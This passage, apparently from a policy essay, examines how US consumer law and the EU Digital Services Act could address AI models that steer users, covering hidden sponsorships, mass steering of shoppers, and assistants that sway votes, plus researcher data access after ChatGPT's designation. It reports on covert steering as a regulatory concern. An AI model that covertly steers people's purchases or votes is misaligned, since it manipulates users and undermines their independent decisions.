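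In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. A hidden sponsorship deal could meet that test. The commission can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury consumers can't reasonably avoid, and a small harm to many people can count as substantial. This unfairness standard suits mass steering of undecided shoppers better than the AI Act's test does. But American and EU consumer law both deal with business practices, so they offer little help when an assistant steers someone's vote.

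The Digital Services Act covers risks to elections. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks that include those to elections, fundamental rights, children and users' well-being. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. It is unclear whether the duties also extend to ordinary chat, although they see a case for including it as a related system.

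The act also requires independent audits and lets approved researchers request data about these risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in the assessment. Researchers studying elections could ask how many voting questions come without a stated preference, and how often the answers favour one party. This data would replace two of the guesses in the priority rule with real figures.
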